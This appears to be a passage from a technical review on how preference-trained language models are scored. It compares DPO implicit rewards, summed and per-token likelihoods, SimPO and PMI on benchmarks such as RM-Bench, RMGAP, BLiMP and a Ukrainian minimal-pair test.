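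The 2.0-point lead on HH-RLHF is small, given that the Chat part of the benchmark has only 129 prompts and counts for a quarter of the average. The difference has the same sign on four datasets, which is better evidence, although all four comparisons come from one model family and one benchmark.

When the reference is missing, the RM-Bench formula sets $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=1$, so the score becomes $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the summed log-likelihood if taken literally. The RewardBench comparison probably used the per-token version. Removing the reference lowers accuracy by 6 to 14 points on RM-Bench and 5 to 18 on RewardBench, but these drops probably come from two different changes of score.

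### How RM-Bench hides a preference for length

RM-Bench deliberately includes large differences in length. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In Chat, the concise versions average 40 tokens, while the detailed ones average 351 tokens if correct and 406 if incorrect. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt.

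Three of the nine comparisons are between responses in the same style. In three others, which the benchmark calls "easy", the correct response has the more elaborate style. In the remaining three, which it calls "hard", the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. These labels fit a reward model that gives higher scores to long, formatted answers, but they are reversed for a score that tends to be higher for short ones. A rule that always picked the plainer style would get 100% on the hard pairs and 0% on the easy ones, and a rule that always picked the more elaborate style would get the reverse. Both would average 50% over the six.

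The overall average therefore barely reflects a preference for length. On the RM-Bench leaderboard, the DPO model Tülu-2-DPO-13B gets 86.9% on easy pairs and 37.7% on hard ones, while SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, also a DPO model, gets 57.5% and 69.4%. Their overall averages are nearly the same, at 63.8% and 64.8%. The first model strongly favors elaborate answers and the second somewhat favors plain ones, so scoring a DPO model as a reward doesn't guarantee that the score is neutral about length.

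The effect of normalization on RM-Bench accuracy is best measured separately on the easy and hard pairs, because gains where the correct response is longer and losses where it is shorter can cancel in the average. Normalization is less likely to change the ranking when both responses are in the same style. The detailed math responses average 500 tokens if correct and 504 if incorrect, so for a typical pair the summed and normalized scores give different rankings only if the two responses have almost the same log-probability per token. In Chat, the incorrect detailed responses are about 16% longer, which gives the summed score a small advantage.

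### A newer benchmark with balanced lengths

*RMGAP*, from May 2026, tests whether a reward model can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, along with prompts that make each response the right choice. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is right for a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual explanation is right for a safety workshop with teenagers.

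This design balances length exactly. For any two responses to the same item, the first is the chosen one under some prompts, and the second is the chosen one under an equal number of others. A score that ignored the prompt, such as one that favored short or long answers, would always rank the same response higher and would be right in exactly half of the comparisons. Accuracy above 50% therefore has to come from the relation between prompt and response. On SHP and the GPT-J pairs, by contrast, length alone could move the summed accuracies far from 50%.

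Explicit reward models rank these pairs more accurately than DPO models do. Tülu 3 8B, Ai2's successor to the models in the 2024 audits, has an explicit reward version and a DPO version, both built on the same base model. The reward model ranks 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. At picking the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%, they get 39.3% and 31.1%. On pairs, Zephyr-7B-beta, the other DPO model in the comparison, gets 54.5%, and the best model overall, the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gets 70.0%.

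This contradicts the conclusion from RM-Bench, even though both benchmarks used the DPO model's reference and so scored it by reward rather than likelihood. The benchmarks used different pairs and models. Liu and colleagues also matched the training data, whereas the two Tülu 3 models share a base model but may have learned from different preferences. Whether DPO models make better or worse reward models than explicit ones evidently depends on more than the reference.

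The summed log-ratio in *RMGAP* may also differ from the formula used to train the Tülu 3 model. According to Ai2's documentation, the script for reproducing Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO uses a length-normalized DPO loss by default. If Ai2 trained the released model this way, the matching reward is the log-ratio per token, the fourth score in the earlier worked example.

The two ratios can easily rank responses differently on *RMGAP*, because its styles range from terse to verbose. Suppose that training raised the log-likelihood of a 100-token response by 5 nats and that of an 800-token response by 16. The summed ratio is higher for the long response, but the per-token ratio is higher for the short one, at 0.05 against 0.02. If length dominates the sum, the long response scores higher whichever prompt the model is given, and the accuracy on those two responses is 50%. Some of the 7.3-point gap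 between the two Tülu 3 models could therefore come from the scoring formula. Scoring the same pairs with the same DPO model and the per-token ratio would show how much.

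## Training experiments that separate reward from likelihood

The released models in the audits differ in data, starting point and training method. Researchers who train their own models can hold these factors fixed and measure how the scores change. In such experiments, DPO widens the reward margin on most training pairs but reverses few likelihood rankings. Other experiments train on likelihood directly, or compare the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs.

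### DPO runs that reversed few likelihood rankings

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with three random seeds per model. Each model went through ordinary fine-tuning and then DPO, with five passes over the data for GPT-2 and Pythia and one for Llama. The researchers tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs and grouped them by whether the reference model and the current model ranked them correctly by summed likelihood.

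The loss fell throughout, and the reward margins grew. But in the Pythia run that the paper describes in detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the growth in the margins came from pairs that were already in the right order. More rankings changed later, when the model was overfitting. The paper reports the same main result for the other models and seeds.

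The untuned Pythia-2.8B ranks 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly by summed likelihood, and Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on chosen responses hardly changes such figures. About 53% of pairs were therefore ranked incorrectly at the start. Correcting a tenth of them would raise accuracy by roughly five points, minus the share of pairs that switch from correct to incorrect.

The loss threshold explains part of this, because when the reference model strongly favors the rejected response, the loss must be extremely low before the likelihood ranking changes. In the hardest example that Chen and colleagues print, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen response is about 150 words of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model favors the short reply by 458 nats, so with $\beta=0.1$ the ranking would change only when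 the loss fell to about $10^{-20}$.

But the threshold can't fully explain this. After training, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three seeds. Every pair starts at 0.693, so in at least one run training moved the margin the wrong way, and even the implicit reward ranked the pair incorrectly. The same is true of the two next-hardest examples, which also have long chosen responses, and of a pair on which the reference model was wrong by only 0.26 nats, where the average loss rose to 0.86. Training on the other pairs must have outweighed the gradient from these pairs.

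Length matters here because Chen and colleagues counted reversals by summed likelihood. The hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones, and a 150-word answer is very unlikely to become more probable than a two-word one. Scoring the same checkpoints by per-token likelihood could give a different number of reversals.

Some of the printed examples are also hard to believe. In one easy pair, the reference model reportedly scores the chosen response 676 nats higher than the rejected one, which is "What is a twice-baked potato?" The model would have to give the eight or so tokens in that question an average log-probability of around −80, far lower than language models normally give even to nonsense. Either the printed text is incomplete or the score covers something else.

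### How both responses can become less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses lose probability. Let $a$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ with respect to the model's parameters and $b$ the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $a-b$. Up to a common positive factor, the log-likelihoods change by

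$$\Delta_{\mathrm{chosen}}=\lVert a\rVert^2-a\cdot b,\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{rejected}}=a\cdot b-\lVert b\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{margin}}=\lVert a-b\rVert^2.$$

The margin never shrinks, but the chosen response becomes less probable whenever $a\cdot b>\lVert a\rVert^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the larger one. If $b=2a$, for example, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by −1, that of the rejected response by −2, and the margin by +1, in units of $\lVert a\rVert^2$. Similar gradients are likely when two responses share much of their wording. Meng and colleagues note that longer responses receive larger updates in DPO because it does not divide the gradient by length.

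The following invented run starts from the reference log-likelihoods of the earlier 20-token and 10-token pair.

| Checkpoint | Chosen | Rejected | Gap in reference ratio | Higher likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −36 | −24 | 0 | rejected |
| Middle | −40 | −34 | +6 | rejected |
| End | −46 | −47 | +13 | chosen |

At the middle checkpoint, the pair counts as correct by reward but incorrect by likelihood. At the end it counts as correct by both, although the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less probable than at the start. The average log-probability of the chosen responses can show this drop in probability, but no preference accuracy can.

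Probabilities must add up to one, so other responses have gained the probability that these two lost. Chen and colleagues point out that some of those responses may be undesirable. The preference data don't label them as preferred or rejected, so the loss doesn't directly control their probabilities.

Falling likelihoods may do particular harm in mathematics, where a chosen and a rejected solution can differ by a single digit. Meng and colleagues offer this as one explanation for results on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. They trained four starting models with nine preference methods. Four of the methods (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) add a term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, while DPO, IPO, KTO, R-DPO and SimPO don't. Grouping their results this way gives the following ranges of accuracy:

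| Starting model | Before | Methods with the added term | Methods without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 44.3–50.0% | 22.7–39.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 64.6–67.4% | 43.9–58.2% |
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 4.8–42.2% | 18.1–38.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 36.9–39.7% | 35.3–40.3% |

On both Llama models, every method with the term beats every method without it. The Mistral models don't show this separation, and RRHF, which has the term, gives by far the worst result on Mistral-Base. The Llama results fit the explanation, but the methods also differ in other ways, and Meng and colleagues mention the training data, the hyperparameters and the chat template as other possible explanations.

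### SimPO and training on the per-token average

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO so that its training score would be a likelihood. They argue that DPO optimizes a likelihood ratio to a reference model, while generation depends on the likelihood itself. Among the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the chosen response had the lower log-likelihood per token in almost half.

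The two scores differ in the reference model and in the division by length. Also scoring the same pairs by summed likelihood would show how much of the mismatch comes from each difference.

SimPO's reward is $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

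The constant $\gamma$ is a target for the reward gap. Meng and colleagues used $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1.6$ for their Mistral-Base model, so the target is 0.8 nats per token. At that gap, a typical token of the chosen response has 2.2 times the probability of a typical token of the rejected one.

A SimPO model ranks a pair correctly by per-token likelihood exactly when its loss on that pair is below $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$, which is 1.78 with these settings. This threshold is the same for every pair, whereas DPO's depends on the reference model's error. SimPO's reward accuracy and per-token likelihood accuracy are identical by construction.

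One reason to divide by length is that training with a summed score concentrates on making long responses more probable. A short chosen response usually starts far ahead of a long rejected one, so the loss on that pair is near zero and the model learns little from it. A long chosen response starts far behind and produces a large gradient. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between response length and per-token log-likelihood was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

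They also tested the models' written responses on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both report win rates, or how often a judge (here GPT-4 Turbo) prefers the model's responses to those of a comparison model. The AlpacaEval figures below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Objective | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
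| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| SimPO with $\gamma=0$ | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |

Removing length normalization lowers AlpacaEval 2 scores by 9.6 points for Mistral-Base and 13.0 points for Mistral-Instruct, and the resulting models produce long, repetitive text. Both drops are far larger than the standard deviation of about one point that Meng and colleagues report for win rates not corrected for length. Setting $\gamma$ to zero clearly hurts Mistral-Base, but the 1.2-point difference for Mistral-Instruct could be noise.

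Part of the drop may come from the scale of the score. A summed log-likelihood gap is often tens of nats, while a per-token gap is usually below one. If the ablation kept $\beta$ at 2 or more, a 10-nat gap would become a reward gap of at least 20, and pairs already in the right order would add almost no gradient. For CPO, which also trains on the summed likelihood, Meng and colleagues tried $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

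SimPO's advantage over DPO in these tests more likely comes from how normalization changes the gradients during training than from a closer match between its reward and generation. Meng and colleagues produced the AlpacaEval responses by ordinary sampling and the Arena-Hard responses by taking the most probable token at each step. Neither procedure uses the per-token average.

When Meng and colleagues increased $\gamma$ in SimPO, reward accuracy on held-out pairs rose while the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell. SimPO's reward is a likelihood, so likelihood accuracy also rose.

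### Judging each model by its own score

Meng and colleagues report that SimPO has higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They scored the SimPO model by its per-token likelihood and the DPO model by its implicit reward.

Comparing each model on the score that its training shaped is fair for someone choosing a reward model, who would use the models that way. It is less useful for deciding which method learned more from the data, because the two scores differ before training begins. DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every response, while the per-token likelihood used by SimPO already ranks responses, and that ranking may be better or worse than chance. A higher final accuracy could therefore reflect a better initial ranking rather than more learning.

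Scoring both the DPO and SimPO models by per-token likelihood would favor SimPO, since only SimPO trains on that order directly. Scoring each model by its log-ratio to its own starting model is also possible, but would favor DPO. The most informative design would score both trained models in both ways and include the starting model's per-token accuracy. If SimPO won under both scores, its lead would not depend on the choice between them. If each model won only on its own score, the experiment would mostly show that each method improves what it optimizes. Summed likelihood would be a useful third score because neither method trains on it.

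### Implicit and explicit rewards under changed data

A DPO model can also score other models' responses, as an alternative to an explicit reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of model on the same preference data, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The training data came from UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

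The explicit model had the higher accuracy in 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. Two further experiments with Gemma-2B each changed one thing. In one, the prompts stayed the same but newer models wrote the responses. In the other, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit model did better in both.

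Across these five settings, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy drops by 3% on average and by at most 7%, apparently relative to the explicit model. The disadvantage is small but consistent. It could depend on the training recipe, because the explicit models trained for one pass over the data, while the DPO models trained for two at a lower learning rate. When Lin and colleagues used the two rewards to label new pairs for further DPO training, the explicit reward also led to the higher win rate, 13.9% against 11.1%.

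### Why an implicit reward follows particular tokens

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proposes that implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones because of how they compute the reward. The two can otherwise share the same network, data and loss. An explicit model multiplies the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, the vector the network produces after the whole response, by a learned weight vector $u$. An implicit model computes its reward from the probabilities of the individual tokens.

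The paper works out how one training step on a pair $(x,y^+,y^-)$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the algebra tractable, it assumes that only the last layer learns, so the hidden representations stay fixed. For the explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive weight. The reward rises if the new response's representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain as well, even if it shares no words with it.

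For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of token positions. Take position $k$ in the new response and position $l$ in the chosen one, and let $p_k$ and $q_l$ be the model's next-token distributions there. The similarity of the two contexts enters the sum multiplied by

$$\rho_{k,l}=\mathbf{1}[\bar y_k=y^+_l]-q_l(\bar y_k)-p_k(y^+_l)+\sum_v p_k(v)\,q_l(v),$$

where the first term is one if the two tokens are the same and zero otherwise. The rejected response contributes a similar sum with the opposite sign.

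Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of one half each in both contexts, and the chosen response has "yes". If the new response also has "yes", $\rho=1-0.5-0.5+0.5=0.5$, and its reward rises when the contexts are similar. If it has "sure", $\rho=0-0.5-0.5+0.5=-0.5$, and its reward falls. Although the two words mean the same thing, making one more probable at a given position makes the other less probable there.

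The paper also proves that if all responses are one token long and the hidden representations are fixed, an implicit model can learn its training set perfectly and still have exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses. Training leaves the output weights of those tokens unchanged, so the two tokens in each pair still have equal log-ratios, and the tie gets half credit. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

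The 50% figure applies only to accuracy measured with the ratio. Training doesn't change the difference in log-likelihood between two unseen tokens, so likelihood accuracy on these pairs stays the same. If the starting model ranked 70% of the pairs correctly by likelihood, so does the trained model, but its reward accuracy is 50%.

A small experiment shows a stronger effect. The researchers trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The chosen responses were four fixed phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were phrases such as "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit reward models both reached 100% accuracy on these phrases. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

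An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward was almost always higher for the wrong answer, which is a more specific failure than not recognizing the paraphrase. The wording of the test probably contributed. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My response would be", and two of the four rejected training phrases begin with "My judgement". Training would have lowered the probability of starting with "My", and therefore the reward of the correct paraphrases. This fits the claim that implicit rewards depend on tokens, but with only two paraphrases on each side, the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary text.

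### Paraphrases, translations, math and code

The larger experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained all of each model's parameters, using three seeds per model. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, in separate runs, on 1,000 pairs of math solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one had changed the meaning.

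The table gives mean accuracies over models and seeds.

| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on RewardMATH | Implicit, trained on RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| – paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| – in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| – in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
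| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench, math | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model is more accurate than the implicit one on all four versions of that test set. The paper concludes that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, but the accuracies support this less clearly than it suggests, because most of the gap precedes any rewording. Paraphrasing lowers the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit model's by 6.7. Translation narrows the gap, lowering the explicit model's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit model's by only about 3.

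The paper's answer to the first part of this objection is that unseen UltraFeedback responses also use different words from the training responses, so the ordinary test set is already a mild test of rewording. That could explain the 10.6-point gap on the original text, but not why the gap shrinks in French and Spanish, where the overlap with the training tokens should be smallest.

The math runs provide much stronger evidence. Both rewards reach about 97% accuracy on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's math pairs, which cover the same subject but come from a different source, the explicit model reaches 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%. The implicit models trained on UltraFeedback reach 73.7% on the same pairs, so implicit models did worse on these math pairs when trained on math than when trained on general chat.

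Implicit rewards do as well as explicit rewards, or better, when the test subject differs from the training subject. After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards lead by 22 points on RewardBench's math pairs and by 8 on code, and they tie with explicit rewards on RewardMATH. After training on math, they lead by 14 points on code. This may help explain why DPO models beat explicit reward models on RM-Bench, where math and code make up half of the average.

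The paper does not establish what causes this advantage. For code, one reason may be that the log-ratio depends mostly on the few tokens where a correct and a faulty program differ, whereas an explicit model has to detect the same small difference in a single vector at the end.

Each test set has only 200 pairs, so the choice of pairs adds a standard error of up to about 3.5 points to each accuracy. The paper's standard deviations, which are mostly below two points, cover only the variation across random seeds. Sampling error may well explain the 3-point gap in French, but the 22-point and 47-point differences are far too large for that.

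Lin and colleagues found no gap on held-out pairs from the training dataset, whereas the gap here is 10.6 points on UltraFeedback. The training recipes are very different. The models here made five passes over a small dataset and ended up ranking more than 99% of its pairs correctly. An implicit reward that has memorized its training responses may depend more on their exact tokens. If so, the gap would shrink with more data and fewer passes.

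### Removing the reference during training

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers tested whether the reference model causes the gap by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with the summed log-likelihood as the reward. Like the usual log-ratio, this reward was less accurate than the explicit models on reworded responses and similarly or more accurate on math and code. The problem with rewording therefore seems to come from computing a reward from token probabilities, with or without a reference model.

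The audits removed the reference only after training. In this experiment, the loss itself uses the likelihood, so reward accuracy and likelihood accuracy are the same number. The result comes from a single starting model, and a reference could still affect the scores of an ordinary DPO model.

The researchers also tried another reward based on a language model's output probabilities. They gave the model the prompt and the response, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on UltraFeedback, this score had an accuracy of 71.4% on the original test pairs, 66.7% on paraphrases and 66.0% in French, all higher than the implicit reward. On RewardBench's math pairs, its accuracy was only 49.7%, similar to the explicit model's. Because the model now reads the response and then predicts a single token, different wordings of the same answer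 no longer compete for probability.

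## Tests on sentence pairs and multiple-choice answers

In preference data, the chosen and rejected responses usually differ in length, wording and content, so it is hard to tell why two scores disagree. The two sentences in a linguist's *minimal pair* differ in only one element, which makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The prompt is empty, the whole sentence counts as the response, and a model passes if it scores the grammatical sentence higher. Accuracy on minimal pairs is therefore a preference accuracy in which a rule of grammar, rather than a human rater, determines the preferred sentence. BLiMP, the collection that established the format for English, has 67,000 pairs.

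Multiple-choice questions work in much the same way. The evaluator appends each answer to the question, computes the answer's log-likelihood, and treats the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. When there are four or five candidates, the evaluator marks the model wrong if the score ranks any incorrect answer above the correct one.

### What one extra token does

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models to test influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. They trained each model once on a full text collection and once on the same collection without the sentences that show a particular grammatical phenomenon. Their main results use summed log-likelihood, and an appendix adds length-normalized accuracies. The table compares their largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens,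 with GPT-2 medium.

| Minimal pairs | New model, summed | New model, per token | GPT-2 medium, summed | GPT-2 medium, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 62.1% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Words such as "ever" that need a negation or similar (BLiMP) | 72.2% | 81.6% | 74.6% | 70.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 58.7% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

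In the first two rows, which model does better depends on the score. On reflexive pronouns, the new model leads GPT-2 by 6.4 points with summed scores but trails it by 6.5 points with per-token scores. On words such as "ever", the new model trails by 2.4 points with summed scores but leads by 10.7 points with per-token scores.

The reflexive pronouns show how this happens. The new model's tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexive pronouns whole. A sentence with one extra token can be less probable than the other and still score better per token, as long as the gap in log-likelihood is smaller than the other sentence's average negative log-likelihood per token. In an invented example, "The girl hurt herself" has four tokens and a negative log-likelihood of 18 nats, while "The girl hurt himself" has five tokens and 20 nats. The correct sentence is about seven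 times as probable, but the wrong one scores better per token, at 4.0 nats against 4.5. It would keep scoring better until it was 90 times less probable than the correct sentence. When "himself" is the right pronoun, the same effect favors the correct sentence.

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias in the summed score, which favors shorter sentences and so accepts too many of the pairs with "himself". This bias is only part of the explanation. Splitting a word into two tokens does not in itself make it less probable, because the product of the two token probabilities is still the word's probability. A well-trained model can get that product right wherever the tokenizer splits the word. The per-token average, however, rises automatically with the extra token, which makes it the more suspect score on these pairs.

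The choice of score also affected the study's main measurement. To test the influence functions, the researchers needed pairs that the full model passed and the filtered model failed. For reflexive pronouns, summed likelihood gave 354 such pairs and per-token likelihood gave 222. Among the ten training sentences that the best method ranked as most influential, the share containing a reflexive pronoun was 30.3% with the summed-likelihood pairs and 46.2% with the per-token pairs. The three methods ranked in the same order with both sets.

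For words such as "anymore", normalization is more clearly at fault. The right sentence is often a whole word longer, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore". On 100 pairs covering several such words, the filtered 5.6-billion-token model passed 54% by summed likelihood and 91% per token. The researchers had removed every sentence containing those words from its training text, so the 91% can hardly reflect knowledge of how to use them. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy by 32 points under the summed score but by only 8 under the per-token score.

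The summed score has the opposite fault here, because adding "not" lowers a sentence's log-probability whether or not "anymore" follows. The smallest model, trained on 68 million tokens of unfiltered text, passed 34% of these pairs by summed likelihood, far below chance, and 81% by per-token likelihood, far above it. A fairer test would subtract the drop in log-probability that "not" causes in the same sentence without "anymore".

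One kind of BLiMP pair sets "Only Peter ever comes here" against the ungrammatical "Even Peter ever comes here", and the new tokenizer splits "only" in two. Normalization can shift the preference only toward the sentence with more tokens, which is the one with "only". Sindlinger and colleagues mistakenly write that it would shift the preference toward "even". A shift toward "only" fits the second row of the table, where normalization raises the new model's accuracy, though that row includes six other kinds of pair.

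Normalization lowers accuracy even more when there are many candidates. The same study tested facts such as a country's capital, with 5 to 60 possible answers, and counted a fact as known only if the right answer ranked first in three different phrasings. On one set of 601 facts, GPT-2 medium's accuracy was 39.6% by summed likelihood and 10.0% per token. A likely reason is that some names have several tokens, and the later ones are almost certain once the first has appeared, which raises the average for those names. Removing the sentences that supported the facts from the training data lowered one model's accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% by summed likelihood but raised it from 7.4% to 8.9% per token, although that rise amounts to only nine facts and may be noise.

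### A Ukrainian test scored three ways

Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 19 open-weight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 minimal pairs. Besides the two likelihood scores, they used a prompted judgement. They showed the model both sentences, labelled with letters, asked in Ukrainian which one followed the norms of the standard language, and compared the probabilities of the two letters as answers. They asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the two margins. The table gives the mean accuracy over all models.

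| Phenomenon | Pairs | Summed | Per token | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agreement | 300 | 95.1% | 88.6% | 83.8% |
| Adjective agreement | 300 | 86.9% | 82.2% | 78.5% |
| Numeral and noun | 300 | 84.5% | 83.9% | 75.6% |
| Case required by a verb | 60 | 76.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| Phrases copied from Russian | 184 | 77.3% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Vocative | 300 | 15.3% | 32.3% | 32.5% |

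When results are weighted by the number of pairs, the two likelihood scores give almost the same total accuracy, 71.6% and 70.7%, but normalization raises accuracy by 17 points on the vocative and lowers it by 12 points on phrases copied from Russian. The correct option tends to be longer in the vocative pairs and shorter in the copied-phrase pairs. For example, the standard expression for "during the year" has two words and the copied one has three, so normalization tends to help the wrong one.

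The vocative is the form a name takes when a speaker addresses the person. Standard Ukrainian requires "Olezhe, come in", but most of the models gave a higher probability to "Oleh, come in". Vocative forms are on average 0.46 tokens longer, but the researchers argue that length alone can't explain the result. Their reason is that a length effect would lower every model's accuracy equally, while Lapa 12B, a model adapted to Ukrainian, reached 95.0% accuracy with per-token scoring.

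That argument is weaker than it looks, because length changes a ranking only when the two sentences are close enough in probability, so its effect differs from model to model. Lapa's accuracy is only 56.0% by summed likelihood, and the 95.0% may overstate its ability. The sixteen models without Ukrainian adaptation provide better evidence. Their accuracy is 7.9% by summed likelihood and still only 22.7% per token, even though per-token scoring tends to favor the longer vocative, so these models do prefer the wrong form. Adaptation also improves accuracy without normalization, from 26.7% for the model Lapa started from to 56.0% for Lapa.

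### Asking the model instead

The prompted judgement does not always agree with either likelihood score, and using it can change a conclusion about training. The study includes six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy in five of the six pairs when measured by summed likelihood, but raised it in four when measured by prompted judgement. Babarytskyi and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model better at answering questions about the norm without improving its knowledge of the norm.

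They also warn that many models choose an answer by its letter rather than by the sentence it labels. Ten of the nineteen models chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than 5% of pairs. Gemma 3 12B, a base model, did so on only 19% of pairs, yet its prompted accuracy of 84.6% was the third highest in the study. The researchers conclude that such an accuracy reflects the strength of a letter preference and not knowledge of grammar.

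Their own formula points to a different reading. Let $c$ be the margin by which the model favors the correct sentence because of its content, and $b$ its preference for the letter that labels the correct sentence in the first order. The two margins and their average are

$$m_1=c+b,\qquad m_2=c-b,\qquad \frac{m_1+m_2}{2}=c.$$

The model chooses the same sentence in both orders only if $c$ is larger than $b$ in absolute value, but averaging cancels a letter preference that is equally strong in both orders. The base version of Lapa 12B, for example, almost never chose the same sentence twice, yet its averaged margins were right on 75.8% of pairs, far above chance for 1,444 pairs. The averaged score can therefore still be informative when low consistency makes single-order accuracy useless.

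The researchers compared summed likelihood with the prompted judgement pair by pair for the four models with a consistency above 60%, and found no significant difference for three of them. For the fourth, Gemma 3 4B, only likelihood was right on 10.4% of pairs, and only the prompted judgement was right on 6.9%. The two methods therefore disagree on 17.3% of pairs, although their accuracies differ by 3.5 points.

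### Subtracting a neutral prompt

Some answers are probable whatever the question is, because they are common phrases or short. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how strongly two things go together, corrects for this by subtracting the answer's log-likelihood under a neutral prompt $u$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid u).$$

The reference ratio compares two models under the same prompt to measure how much training raised an answer's probability, whereas PMI measures the effect of the question by comparing one model's probabilities under two prompts. A model that has had no preference training is its own reference, so its reference ratio is zero for every answer, but PMI can still rank the answers.

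Suppose the question is which animal lays eggs. A model gives "a dog" a log-likelihood of −4 after the question and −5 after a neutral prompt, and "a platypus" −7 and −13. The dog has the higher summed score, but the platypus has the higher PMI, 6 to 1, because the question made that answer about 400 times as probable and the dog less than three times. If a reference model gave the two answers −5 and −7.5 after the question, the reference ratios would be 1 for the dog and 0.5 for the platypus, so the dog would again score higher.

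If the neutral prompt gives each answer its overall probability, Bayes' rule turns the score around:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}=\log P(x\mid y)-\log P(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so PMI ranks answers by how well they predict the question. This removes the advantage of common answers, but also any advantage an answer has because it is more often true. PMI also depends on the neutral prompt, much as the reference ratio depends on the reference model.

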